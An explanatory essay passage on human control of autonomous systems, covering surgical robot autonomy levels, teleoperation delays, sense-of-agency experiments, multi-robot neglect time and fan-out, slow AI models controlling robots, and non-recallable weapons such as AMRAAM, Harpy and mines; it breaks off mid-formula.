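Other surgical robots leave the surgeon less control while they work. Examples in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) include ROBODOC, which mills a cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant, and CyberKnife, which delivers radiation to a target. Both follow a plan made from images before treatment, and people interrupt them only in an emergency. Correcting the milling tool by hand would bring back the imprecision that the robot is there to avoid.

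Other robots leave the tool in the surgeon's hand but push back if it approaches a forbidden area. The motors can resist within milliseconds, but a surgeon may need several tenths of a second to notice a slip and stop. While the motors resist, the surgeon has less control over the tool, and the patient is safer.

Ficuciello and colleagues propose matching the form of human control to the robot's level of autonomy. They start from an existing six-level scale for medical robots and concentrate on its first four levels, because they consider the last two too remote:

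| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the surgeon's hands, with filtering and scaling | Direct every movement and check that the result is as intended |
| 1 | Guides or restricts the surgeon's movements | Override the robot, with enough time and information to judge when to do so |
| 2 | Carries out a task that the surgeon has chosen | Watch with hands off the controls and intervene promptly |
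| 3 | Works out a strategy for a task | Understand the strategy and decide in time whether to approve it |

They add that robots at the same level can need different amounts of supervision. ROBODOC works on rigid bone, which changes little during milling. STAR, an experimental robot that has stitched the intestines of an anaesthetised pig, works on soft tissue that shifts with breathing and blood flow. Both are at level 2 when they carry out a chosen task, but STAR's supervisor has to check more often because the operation can go wrong sooner and less predictably.

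Matching control to autonomy has a drawback. Automated stitching of tiny vessels could let less experienced surgeons offer operations that few can do today. But if only the most experienced surgeons can judge when the robot is making a mistake, the others can't supervise it properly.

Ficuciello and colleagues also ask whether a robot should sometimes act without approval. If it can plan and act faster than a person, it might start by default and give the surgeon a short time to veto. For severe bleeding, as from an aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery), they consider giving the surgeon no say over a limited task such as stabilising the patient. They call this "restricted unconditional autonomy" and note that no robot had it yet.

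The argument for letting the robot start treatment without approval is strong if the patient would suffer serious harm while a surgeon was deciding. But that argument doesn't justify preventing the surgeon from stopping the robot afterwards. If the treatment takes several minutes, the surgeon has time to notice a mistake and intervene. Removing the veto requires a further reason, such as evidence that surgeons would stop correct treatments more often than wrong ones.

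### Whether some delay marks the end of direct control

Researchers disagree about the longest acceptable delay. Nankaku and colleagues recommend 100 ms, Marescaux and colleagues estimated about 300 ms, and many publications give 150 ms. Stephen Bartlett, a transplant surgeon at the University of Illinois Chicago, told the university's news site that the 150 ms limit is "just conjecture". His team found that surgeons could still operate safely with a delay of 378 ms, including 300 ms added to imitate a satellite link. He also said nobody had done real experiments on the question, but this overlooks the simulator studies. Those studies are compatible with his team's finding, since surgeons can be slower or less precise at 150 ms and still operate safely at 378 ms.

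The measurements show no sharp threshold. In the 2014 experiment with sixteen students, a smooth exponential curve fitted the average times almost perfectly. Averages can hide sudden changes that occur at different delays for different people, but in that case no single threshold would apply to everyone.

The stability limit for continuous correction also falls gradually as the delay grows. By the formula kτ < π/2, a surgeon who sees an error of 1 cm must correct it at less than about 10 cm a second with a delay of 155 ms, 5 cm a second with 300 ms and 2 cm a second with 700 ms. The real limits are lower because the formula leaves out the surgeon's reaction time.

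The switch to moving and waiting is the best candidate for a change in the kind of control, because the surgeon stops steering continuously and starts planning short steps. But better equipment can make longer delays manageable. In a stitching test in *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, operators working with a 900 ms delay tore the tissue in 7 of 15 stitches without a predictive aid and in 3 of 15 with one. KeAi's *Geostationary Satellite Breaks Down Geographical Barriers in Ultra-Remote Robotic Hepatectomy* reports that, over a satellite link with a 632 ms delay, prediction kept the robot arm's error to about 0.3 mm, compared with more than 2 mm for conventional methods.

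A delay of a few hundred milliseconds therefore makes direct control harder but still possible. Even a surgeon who moves and waits still commands every movement. Control changes more clearly when the robot takes over part of the task because no person could respond fast enough, which can happen even without a transmission delay. Marescaux and colleagues describe efforts to build robots that move in time with a beating heart, so that the surgeon can operate as if the heart were still. The surgeon would decide where to cut, and the robot would follow the heartbeat by itself.

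## Laboratory experiments on how delay changes the feeling of control

Surgeons can lose precision through a delay they don't notice, so performance is a poor guide to how much control people feel. Psychologists have measured that feeling, called the sense of agency, mostly with very simple tasks, such as pressing a key that sounds a tone, where they can change only the delay.

### Two measures of the sense of agency

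The obvious way to measure the feeling of control is to ask participants after a trial to rate how far they caused an event, for example from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Ratings are easy to understand, but *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that they may reflect what participants think the experimenter expects. Participants may also give a high rating just because they know they pressed the key.

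Intentional binding is the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Many researchers use it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, treating greater compression as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002) introduced the measure. Nine people watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds and pressed a key whenever they chose. A tone sounded 250 ms after the key press. In separate blocks, they reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone.

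For comparison, a magnetic pulse to the brain sometimes made the participant's hand twitch, and the tone followed the twitch. In a third condition, the researchers aimed the pulse at a different part of the brain, where it produced only an audible click. The table shows how far each event seemed to move, compared with the same event on its own:

| Before the tone | Shift of the first event | Shift of the tone | Change in the perceived interval |
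|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click only | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

In a second experiment, twelve students pressed the key and heard the tone after 250, 450 or 650 ms. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the tone seemed 97, 35 and 11 ms early. When the delays came in random order, it seemed 32 ms early at 250 ms and slightly late at the longer delays. Binding therefore faded over about half a second and was weaker when people couldn't predict the delay. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the same 250 ms delay shifted the tone by 46 ms in one group and 97 ms in the other.

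### How ratings change as the delay grows

The clearest sign of a threshold comes from people who moved a hand continuously. In *'Robot' Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback* (Ismail and Shimada, 2016), sixteen students wore a sensor glove and watched a virtual hand copy their movements. A mirror hid the real hand and made the virtual one appear in roughly the same place. The delay ranged from 90 to 590 ms in steps of 100 ms, and the students answered a questionnaire after two minutes at each delay.

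With delays of up to 190 ms, the students felt that they were causing the movements and that the hand was their own. Both ratings dropped sharply between 190 and 290 ms. From 290 to 490 ms, the students still felt some agency but no longer felt that the hand was theirs. At 590 ms, their agency ratings were close to neutral. The sharp drop came just below the 300 ms delay at which surgeons on a simulator became measurably slower.

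Ratings fall much more slowly when people make a single action and wait for its result. In *The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency*, participants' ratings averaged about 5.7 out of 9 at a delay of 500 ms and 5.3 at 1,250 ms. They rated passive trials at about 2.5 at every delay.

Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026), in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, collected both ratings and the indirect measure, binding, in virtual reality. Seventy people pressed a button that lit a virtual bulb after 200, 400 or 600 ms. On other trials, the experimenter pushed the participant's finger down. For half the participants, the virtual body's hands stayed still, and ratings fell slightly between 200 and 600 ms. For the other half, the virtual hands moved with their own, and ratings did not measurably decline. This second group still said at 600 ms that they had lit the bulb,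 but they showed binding only at 200 ms. The first group showed no binding at any delay.

The difference between the tasks probably explains why some results look abrupt and others gradual. A person who moves a hand continuously sees a mismatch with every change of direction, while a person who presses a button sees one late event and usually has no other cause to credit for it. People can also notice a delay and still regard the result as their own. *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment* reports that people perceive a delay of about 200 ms between a movement and the picture of it, but that in one experiment they attributed movements to themselves rather than to an outside cause at delays of up to 1,100 ms.

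The content of delayed feedback can matter more than the length of the delay. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, participants controlled a display with their brain signals. When it moved as they intended, they reported agency on 84% of trials at the shortest delay and 58% at the longest. When it moved the wrong way, they reported agency on 20% to 34% of trials, with no clear effect of delay.

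Experiments with physical robots are rarer, and few vary the delay systematically. In *Fluidic Body* (2026), people guided a swarm of small robots with their hands and rated their agency clearly above the midpoint of the scale. They complained most often about the lag between their hands and the swarm, and a few said it weakened their sense of control.

A longer delay can accompany a stronger sense of agency. *Removal of proprioception by BCI raises a stronger body ownership illusion* compared two ways of closing a humanlike robot's hands. Operators either grasped with their own hands, which the robot copied, or only imagined grasping while a computer read their brain signals. They felt more agency when they imagined the movement, although the robot took longer to respond. This is probably because operators who really grasped could feel their own hands close before they saw the robot's hands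 close, while those who imagined grasping had no such sensation to compare with what they saw.

Engineers can therefore try to preserve the feeling of control by shortening the delay or by changing what the operator senses:

- Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, showed humanoids copying the movements of an operator's whole body in November 2026. UA.NEWS's *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026) gives the company's figures for the delay as 80 to 100 ms, which is in the range where Ismail and Shimada's students felt most in control.
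- *MESSPa* (2026) describes a shoulder pad for people who operate a detachable robot arm. Small balloons press on the shoulder to indicate where the arm is.

### Automation can weaken the feeling without adding delay

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, varied how much of a task a computer did. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, enter it and press a button to execute it. There were four conditions:

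- The participant did all three steps.
- The computer chose the heading, and the participant entered and executed it.
- The computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything while the participant watched.

A message reported the outcome 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after the command. Participants estimated this interval each time. At the end of each block, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step the computer took over, the ratings fell and the estimated intervals grew longer, which suggests weaker binding. At 750 ms, however, automation had no significant effect on the estimates, which is surprising because Haggard and colleagues found the strongest binding at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the best interval for binding depends on the task.

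In the first three conditions, the aircraft did not turn until the participant pressed the button, but people felt less like the cause when the computer had made the choice. A supervisor who is given an approve button may therefore keep the power to prevent an action but lose much of the feeling of control.

People can also keep feeling in control while automation does most of the work. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had two groups of 30 people follow a moving target with a joystick and rate their control after each trial. The participants were not told that a computer was correcting the cursor. With 90% assistance, a cursor that should have been 100 pixels from the target appeared only 10 pixels away. People felt more control with 33% assistance than with none, and at 80% to 90% their ratings did not differ significantly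 from those for unaided control. At 95% assistance, ratings fell below those for unaided control, and they fell further when the joystick had no effect at all.

Berberian and colleagues' participants saw the computer take over whole steps, whereas Ueda and colleagues' participants kept moving the joystick, saw good results and apparently credited themselves. The 90% figure is specific to this task. Ueda and colleagues expect the turning point to be higher for a machine that responds slowly, such as a tanker, because its operator can't easily predict what each command will do.

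*Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* cites studies in which assistance increased people's sense of agency over systems with unpredictable delays, as long as it improved their performance. When people can't match each action to its effect, they seem to judge their control by how well the task is going. A robot that corrects late commands sent over a poor connection could therefore make its remote operator feel more in control while the operator's real influence shrinks.

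### Feeling like the cause of someone else's action

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley made people feel that they had intended something another person did. A participant and a confederate of the experimenters, whom the participant believed to be another participant, rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved the cursor over a picture of about fifty small objects and stopped it every half minute or so.

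On some trials, the confederate had secret instructions to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan. The participant heard the word "swan" through headphones 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Participants then rated how much they had intended the stop. Ratings were higher when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after, even though the confederate had made every stop.

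Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people infer that they caused an event when a matching thought comes shortly before it and no other cause is obvious. Their experiment supports a more modest claim, that timing influences this judgement when people are already unsure of the cause. The highest average ratings were only somewhat above the middle of the scale, and participants had good reason to be unsure who had stopped the board, since both people were touching it. A robot's supervisor is often unsure in the same way, and one who thinks "slow down" a second before the robot brakes by itself may feel responsible for the braking.

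### Whether binding measures agency

Critics of intentional binding argue that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, whether or not a person is the cause. One critic's blog post, NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), calls the effect causal binding. Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and colleagues tested the idea in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, using virtual reality to match what people perceived with and without an intentional action. They found equally strong binding in both cases.

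The involuntary twitches in Haggard and colleagues' experiment seem to contradict this, because they also preceded a tone but produced the opposite of binding. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on intention. It assumes that people expect a certain interval between a cause and its effect, and perceive the actual interval as closer to the expected one than it is.

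The explanation works because people perceived the twitch late. On its own, the twitch seemed to happen 83 ms after it really did, compared with 6 ms for a key press and 15 ms for the tone. Without any binding, the twitch and the tone should therefore have seemed 182 ms apart, and the key press and the tone 259 ms apart. If people expected about 220 ms, perception would stretch the first interval and compress the second. The perceived intervals did shift in those directions, but both went past 220 ms, to 240 ms for the twitch and 198 ms for the key press. With only nine participants, the overshoot may be due to chance.

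Defenders of intentional binding can point to experiments in which a person's own action shortens the perceived delay more than causality alone does. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, children and adults judged the delay between two events. The delay seemed shorter when one event caused the other, even if the experimenter acted, and shorter still when the participants acted themselves. The odds of a higher estimate were 26% greater for the experimenter's actions than for the participants' own. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, which sides with the critics, argues that any effect of intention is small.

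Neither side can easily explain Mariano and colleagues' results. Pressing the button lit the bulb whether participants pressed it themselves or the experimenter pushed their finger down, so causation was the same. At 200 ms, with virtual hands that moved, people perceived the interval as shorter when they acted voluntarily, as the defenders would expect. At 600 ms, they perceived it as shorter when the experimenter pushed.

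Binding probably reflects perceived causation plus a small effect of acting oneself, so on its own it is a poor measure of an operator's sense of agency. It may be especially unreliable for work with machines, since *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding was related to the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer. Berberian and colleagues' main finding still holds despite this problem, because their participants' direct ratings fell too.

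### Who appears to be in control

Unlike the operator, an audience that sees only the robot cannot compare its movements with the operator's intentions. If a humanoid holds out its hand half a second after a guest does, the pause looks natural whether software or a hidden person controls the robot.

Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots danced, served drinks and talked with guests at a company event on 10 October 2024. Reporters then found that people had remotely controlled many of these actions, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *テスラが人型ロボットOptimusの遠隔操作によるデモを自律動作であるかのように披露した*, a Japanese web page that cites Business Insider Japan. Critics called the presentation misleading. An executive at the chip maker Nvidia replied that remote operation is itself an achievement. That is true, but it doesn't help spectators who thought the robots were acting on their own.

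Hidden operators may be common. DonanımHaber's *MIT'ten çarpıcı rapor*, a Turkish news article, describes an MIT report that found them behind many humanoid demonstrations across the industry. Viewers often have no way to check. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers. Three, all from the company Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, one had partial labels, and five gave no indication. The site did not check the last. A missing label doesn't show that anyone was operating the robot.

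Some companies openly say that people sometimes operate their robots remotely. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes NEO, a $20,000 home robot from 1X that does only the simplest tasks alone. For harder chores, the owner books a session in which an employee in California operates the robot. A visitor might not know that a person is controlling it, though the owner does.

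Beliefs about control affect how people treat a robot. Kim and colleagues report that people who fully control a robot's movements tend to see it as a tool rather than a colleague, whereas people tend to see an autonomous robot as an agent with its own intentions. The evidence for the first claim is indirect, since it comes from a 2008 study of disclosure between people and robots. Kim and colleagues also cite a collision-avoidance experiment in which people were less likely to swerve out of the way of autonomous robots than of teleoperated ones. A hidden operator could therefore change how bystanders move around a robot, as well as what they think of it.

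### When felt, attributed and actual control separate

People feel more control than they have when someone or something else produces the result they intended. In Ueda and colleagues' experiment, the computer produced most of the accuracy, and in Wegner and Wheatley's, the confederate made the stops. Participants in both experiments were moving something at the same time, which made the mistake easier. Short delays also make it more likely, because an event that closely follows a thought or movement looks like its result.

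People can also make the opposite error and feel little control when their commands work but take effect late. With a delay of 590 ms, the virtual hand still copied every movement of the student's hand, but the student no longer felt much agency. Rover scientists plan a robot's work instead of steering it, and they can feel present on Mars despite far longer delays.

People can feel less in control of a robot when someone else is involved, even if what they can do with it stays the same. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people about household robots. A third party programming or operating the robot reduced their sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. NEO's owner might therefore feel less in control when an employee operates it to do the laundry than when software does, even though the owner doesn't steer it in either case. The sample was small and mostly young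 women, so the size of the effect in other groups is unknown.

Observers, like operators, can see control where there is none or miss it where it exists. Someone with access to the robot can settle whether the operator has control by interrupting the operator's commands and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes. Berberian and colleagues left open whether a stronger feeling of control makes people better at controlling an aircraft.

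## One operator and several robots: how long a robot can be left alone

In laboratory experiments on the feeling of control, researchers usually set the delay. A person who supervises several robots unintentionally creates delays, because each robot has to wait while the person deals with the others. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University began to measure how long a robot can be left alone.

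### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich proposed plotting a robot's effectiveness against the time since its user last paid attention to it. For a robot driving to a target, effectiveness might be how fast it gets closer. The curve falls as the robot drifts off course, runs out of instructions or meets an obstacle it can't handle. Neglect time is how long the curve takes to drop below a minimum that the designer chooses, so a higher minimum gives a shorter neglect time.

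Interaction time is how long a person needs, on average, to bring a robot back to its best performance. The person spends most of this time thinking. Olsen and Goodrich divide the work into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands.

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured both times with 40 students who drove simulated robots through mazes. Some used a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and some gave it a list of points to visit. Whenever a student finished with a robot, the computer made it unavailable for 5 to 60 seconds. Meanwhile, the student drove a second robot or did arithmetic.

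After 30 seconds of neglect, robots with a list of points were still working at about 40% of their capacity, while the others were at or near zero. Robots also took time to recover when the student came back, because the student first had to work out where the robot was and what it was doing. A robot's performance can drop further during that time, so an operator who wants to keep it above the minimum has to return before it falls that far.

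Results differed somewhat with a real robot. Eight students guided one through a condemned building and played Tetris between instructions. While a student was attending to the robot, it performed better with instructions for the next junction than with a list of points, but with junction instructions its performance fell faster once the student looked away. The list worked less well than in the simulation because the robot could not always determine its exact position.

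### How many robots one person can manage

Suppose a robot works acceptably for 60 seconds after each set of instructions, and giving the instructions takes 15 seconds. Once the operator has dealt with the first robot, there are 60 seconds before it needs help again. That is enough time for four other robots, which makes five in total:

number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60 / 15 + 1 = 5

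Researchers call this number fan-out. The formula assumes that the robots are identical, work independently and need help one after another. It also assumes that the operator never rests, since five 15-second interactions fill the whole 75-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. This operator would be busy 60% of the time with three robots and 80% with four, so a 70% limit would allow only three.

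Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), directly measured how many robots one person could keep working at once. Eight people, each with 18 robots available, raced for prizes to find targets in simulated mazes. On average, they kept 1.5 robots working at once when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when the robots bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots planned a way around them.

In another competition, tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut the number that one person could keep moving from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. A faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner, and its operator still needs as much time to think.

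An operator can manage more robots by commanding them in groups, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out. If one 15-second command directs five robots, the operator in the example could manage five groups, or 25 robots. The advantage disappears when the robots in a group run into different problems and need separate help.

### Queues and lost awareness

Real robots don't take turns to need help. If two need it at once, one has to wait. A robot may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed its problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

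number of robots = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 15 seconds, the operator in the example can manage 60 / 30 + 1 = 3 robots instead of 5.

To measure such waits, they had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack ground targets. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The drones waited for three reasons:

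| Why a drone waited | Average time |
|---|---|
| The operator was working out and sending a solution | 81.5 s |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35.0 s |
| The operator had not noticed the problem | 263.7 s |

The first wait is part of interaction time. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped.

The drop was 36% when the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Even with this much automation, operators overlooked drones that needed a new plan. Another version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Some of its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that already needed help. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

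Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, checked the formulas against actual performance. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robot still inside. Larger teams collected more objects, up to a size of six, but teams of six and eight lost more robots. The best size was between four and six.

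Neither formula predicted this reliably. The original gave a higher estimate when the researchers measured a larger team, because neglect time grew with team size. People with two robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, while people with eight sent them further away and let them run. Neglect time therefore depends on the operator's workload and trust as well as on the robot.

The formula with waiting time gave steadier answers, but they were too low, possibly because it treats all waiting as time the operator loses. An operator does lose time by overlooking a problem, but a robot waits in a queue because the operator is busy helping another one.

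Queues can form even when the operator has plenty of spare time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help one robot arm needed while it learned various tasks. In the most demanding case, it needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work. Ten such arms would occupy a shared operator about 31% of the time. But if they needed help at random moments, about a quarter of their requests would come while the operator was helping another arm.

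The operator then has to decide which robot to help first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a similar problem where several AI agents wait for answers from one person. If every answer takes equally long and the agents can do nothing else while waiting, it is best to answer the most important question first. This rule may fail for robots with deadlines, since a less important robot may be seconds from a collision while a more important one can safely wait. The operator also has to notice which robot needs help, and *Attune* (2026) finds that designers still have little evidence on how a robot should behave to attract an operator's attention.

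### When neglect becomes an intervention gap

Neglect time is how long a person may look away from a robot, whereas an intervention gap is how long the person can't act. Olsen and Goodrich describe communication latency as analogous to neglect. This is reasonable for a designer, because a robot that can work alone for 20 minutes can do so whether its operator is busy elsewhere or waiting for a signal. But neglect leaves the operator more control than latency does, because an operator who looks away from a nearby robot can look back after five seconds and stop it, while a team on Earth can't stop a rover on Mars that quickly.

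An operator with several robots cannot always intervene when one of them needs help. Suppose the operator is steering a fourth robot away from a ledge when the first robot turns towards a wall. If the operator can safely let go of the fourth robot, the first has to wait only until the operator notices its problem and switches to it. If letting go would send the fourth robot over the ledge, nobody can help the first until the fourth is safe. Time during which the operator could have chosen to ignore the first robot has become an intervention gap, even though the robot's communication link still works. A button that stops every robot at once would close the gap, provided that stopping is safe for all of them.

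Neglect time also differs from time to harm. A robot that stops at every obstacle has a short neglect time, but may do no damage while it waits. A fast vehicle can make excellent progress until it hits someone. Neglect time is an average, so a robot that usually manages for 60 seconds may sometimes need help after 10. Fan-out therefore measures productivity, and an operator who can keep five robots busy can't necessarily prevent all five from causing harm.

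### A formula for time without supervision

Neglect times in these experiments lasted seconds or minutes. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a formula for a similar quantity in AI systems that pass work to one another, such as one program that writes code and another that checks it. He calls it autonomy time, the expected time a system can run without human intervention before its quality falls below an acceptable level:

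T = (C − p − λH) / μ

- C is the best quality the system can achieve, measured as the share of its outputs that are correct.
- p is the lowest acceptable quality.
- H is the complexity of the work in bits, which rises as the system's choices of route, tools and timing become less predictable.
- λ is the quality lost per bit of complexity.
- μ is the rate at which quality drifts downwards.

The numerator is a buffer, the amount of quality the system can lose before someone has to intervene. Suppose the sorting arm can put at most 95% of parts in the right bin, and its owner accepts no less than 85%. The arm chooses equally often among four routes, which adds 2 bits of complexity, and each bit lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points. The buffer is 0.95 − 0.85 − 0.04 = 0.06. If wear and dust lower accuracy by another percentage point a day, the arm can run alone for 0.06 / 0.01 = 6 days.

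The formula assumes that quality falls at a constant average rate and that this drift outweighs random variation. The underlying model also assumes that each output is simply right or wrong and that the parts of the system fail independently. Azevedo tested the formula only in simulations built on the same assumptions. Doubling the drift halved the autonomy time, as predicted, but the formula overestimated autonomy times by about 20%, so the six days calculated for the arm might be five. The formula also doesn't predict sudden failures, such as a gripper breaking on the second day.

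Supervisors can misjudge the buffer if they see only corrected work. In one of Azevedo's examples, a system gets 67% of its outputs right and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so the finished work is 90% correct. Someone who looks only at the finished work may think the system needs less supervision than it does. He therefore recommends recording quality before and after correction.

### Robots that are slow to decide

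So far, the person has been the slow part of the system, but a large AI model controlling a robot can be slower than the person. The model processes camera images, chooses an action and sends a command. While it computes the next command, the robot carries on with the last one, and the model can't respond to anything that happens in the meantime.

In *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal*, Zhan, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested such robots on 18 simulated tasks in which an action succeeds only within a limited time. That time averaged 21.8 seconds when the robot's own action started it, as when the robot applied glue that would dry. It averaged 18.1 seconds when visible signs came first, such as milk about to boil over, and 2.2 seconds when there was no warning, as with a falling cup.

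One of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 12 to 131 seconds per decision, depending on the software that connected it to the robot. In real time, all eight combinations of model and software scored zero. Five people who controlled the same simulated arms by hand scored 85%.

The researchers then counted only a tenth of the models' computing time, as if they ran 10 times faster, and the best score rose to 36%. When they counted only a hundredth, it rose to 51%. Slow decisions therefore explain many of the failures, but not all. The models used high reasoning settings, and lower settings might give faster but worse decisions.

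A robot can act too late even when each decision takes less than the time available, because most tasks need several decisions and the arm also needs time to move. In one trial, a model had 7.1 seconds left to turn off the heat under the milk, and each decision took 5 seconds. It acted at once and succeeded. If it had looked again first, it would have needed two decisions, which would have taken 10 seconds.

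A human supervisor may be able to react during the model's gaps, but only if the stop command goes straight to the motors instead of waiting for the model to read it. Stopping the arm would prevent a collision but wouldn't catch a falling cup.

The model can also write a short program that reacts to the robot's sensors without a new decision each time. In one trial with computation sped up tenfold, a model took 4.1 seconds to write such a program, which then entered a code on a keypad in 1.4 seconds. This is supervisory control with the model in the human's place, and as with a human supervisor, the robot has to wait for the next decision if something happens that the program can't handle.

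## Weapons that cannot be recalled after launch

For some weapons, the decision to launch them or put them in place is the last one a person can make. After that, no command can stop the weapon or change its target. The intervention gap lasts until the weapon hits something, runs out of fuel or stops working. By contrast, an operator can usually come back to a neglected robot, and the supervisor of a defensive system has a few seconds to act.

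### A missile, a loitering munition and a mine

The AMRAAM is an American air-to-air missile. Normally the pilot picks out an aircraft on the fighter's radar and launches. At long range, the missile first flies towards where the target should be, and the fighter can send it corrections. For the last part of the flight, the missile switches on its own radar and needs no more help, which is why pilots call it a fire-and-forget weapon. If it switches on its radar 15 km from the target and closes at 1.25 km a second, the last part takes 12 seconds.

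Its predecessor, the Sparrow, followed the echoes of the fighter's radar, so the pilot had to keep that radar on the target until the missile hit. The pilot could call off the attack by turning away, but to complete it had to keep flying roughly towards an enemy who could shoot back.

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Before launch, its crew sets a search area and the types of radar signal to look for. Harpy can search for hours, and when it detects a matching signal it dives into the radar. The crew does not know which radar it will hit, or where or when. A related model, Harop, has a camera and a radio link that let an operator choose the target and break off the attack, so Harpy's long period without human intervention is a design choice.

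A mine stays in place until a target triggers it. The soldier who lays it knows where it will explode, but not when or who will set it off. Landmines can work for decades, so the victim may be a farmer born after the war ended.

| Weapon | Typical gap | What people know and fix at the last decision | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-to-air missile | Seconds | One particular aircraft, its position and its speed | The target turns, or another aircraft comes into the missile's view |
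| Harpy | Hours | A search area and types of radar signal | A radar moves next to civilians, friendly forces switch on a similar radar, or a ceasefire begins |
| Mine | Months or years | An exact place and a trigger, such as a certain weight | Soldiers leave, civilians return, or the war ends |

A short gap does not protect against mistakes people make before launch. If a pilot mistakes an airliner for a bomber, the missile will hit the airliner even if little changes in the 12 seconds after launch.

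### Where the loop begins

The AMRAAM pilot is in the loop if the action is the whole attack, from choosing an aircraft to destroying it, but no one is in the loop if the action is only the last 12 seconds, when the missile finds the target with its own radar and steers into it. People who disagree about whether such a missile is autonomous may agree about what the missile and the pilot do, and differ only about when the loop starts.

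Measuring the interval between human interventions from the launch decision makes more sense for the missile than for Harpy. The pilot has already chosen which aircraft to destroy, while Harpy's crew has chosen only a type of target and leaves the weapon to select the specific one.

Diplomats have made a similar distinction in talks on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the treaty's group of governmental experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the description, which covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it.

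In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the group's chair explains how to read the description. A weapon counts as autonomous if personnel give it a category of target and let it find members of that category. It is different if personnel have picked out a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. This reading would cover Harpy but probably not an ordinary missile shot.

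The chair also said that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A pilot can also launch an AMRAAM without choosing a target, and it then attacks the first suitable one its radar finds. Because it can do this, the missile might count as autonomous even when the pilot has chosen the target. Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! article, thinks the emphasis on capability could even make parts of a sensor network count, merely because they might contribute to an attack.

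### How information ages

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, allows attacks only on military targets. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both rules depend on facts that can change. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study for a joint project of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of a house that stops being a military target when enemy soldiers move out. The study argues that an attack's lawfulness depends on whether the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings remain valid after the weapon starts.

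A simple model shows how much the length of the gap can matter. Suppose that the facts behind an attack are equally likely to change in any given hour:

chance that the facts have changed = 1 − e^(−rt)

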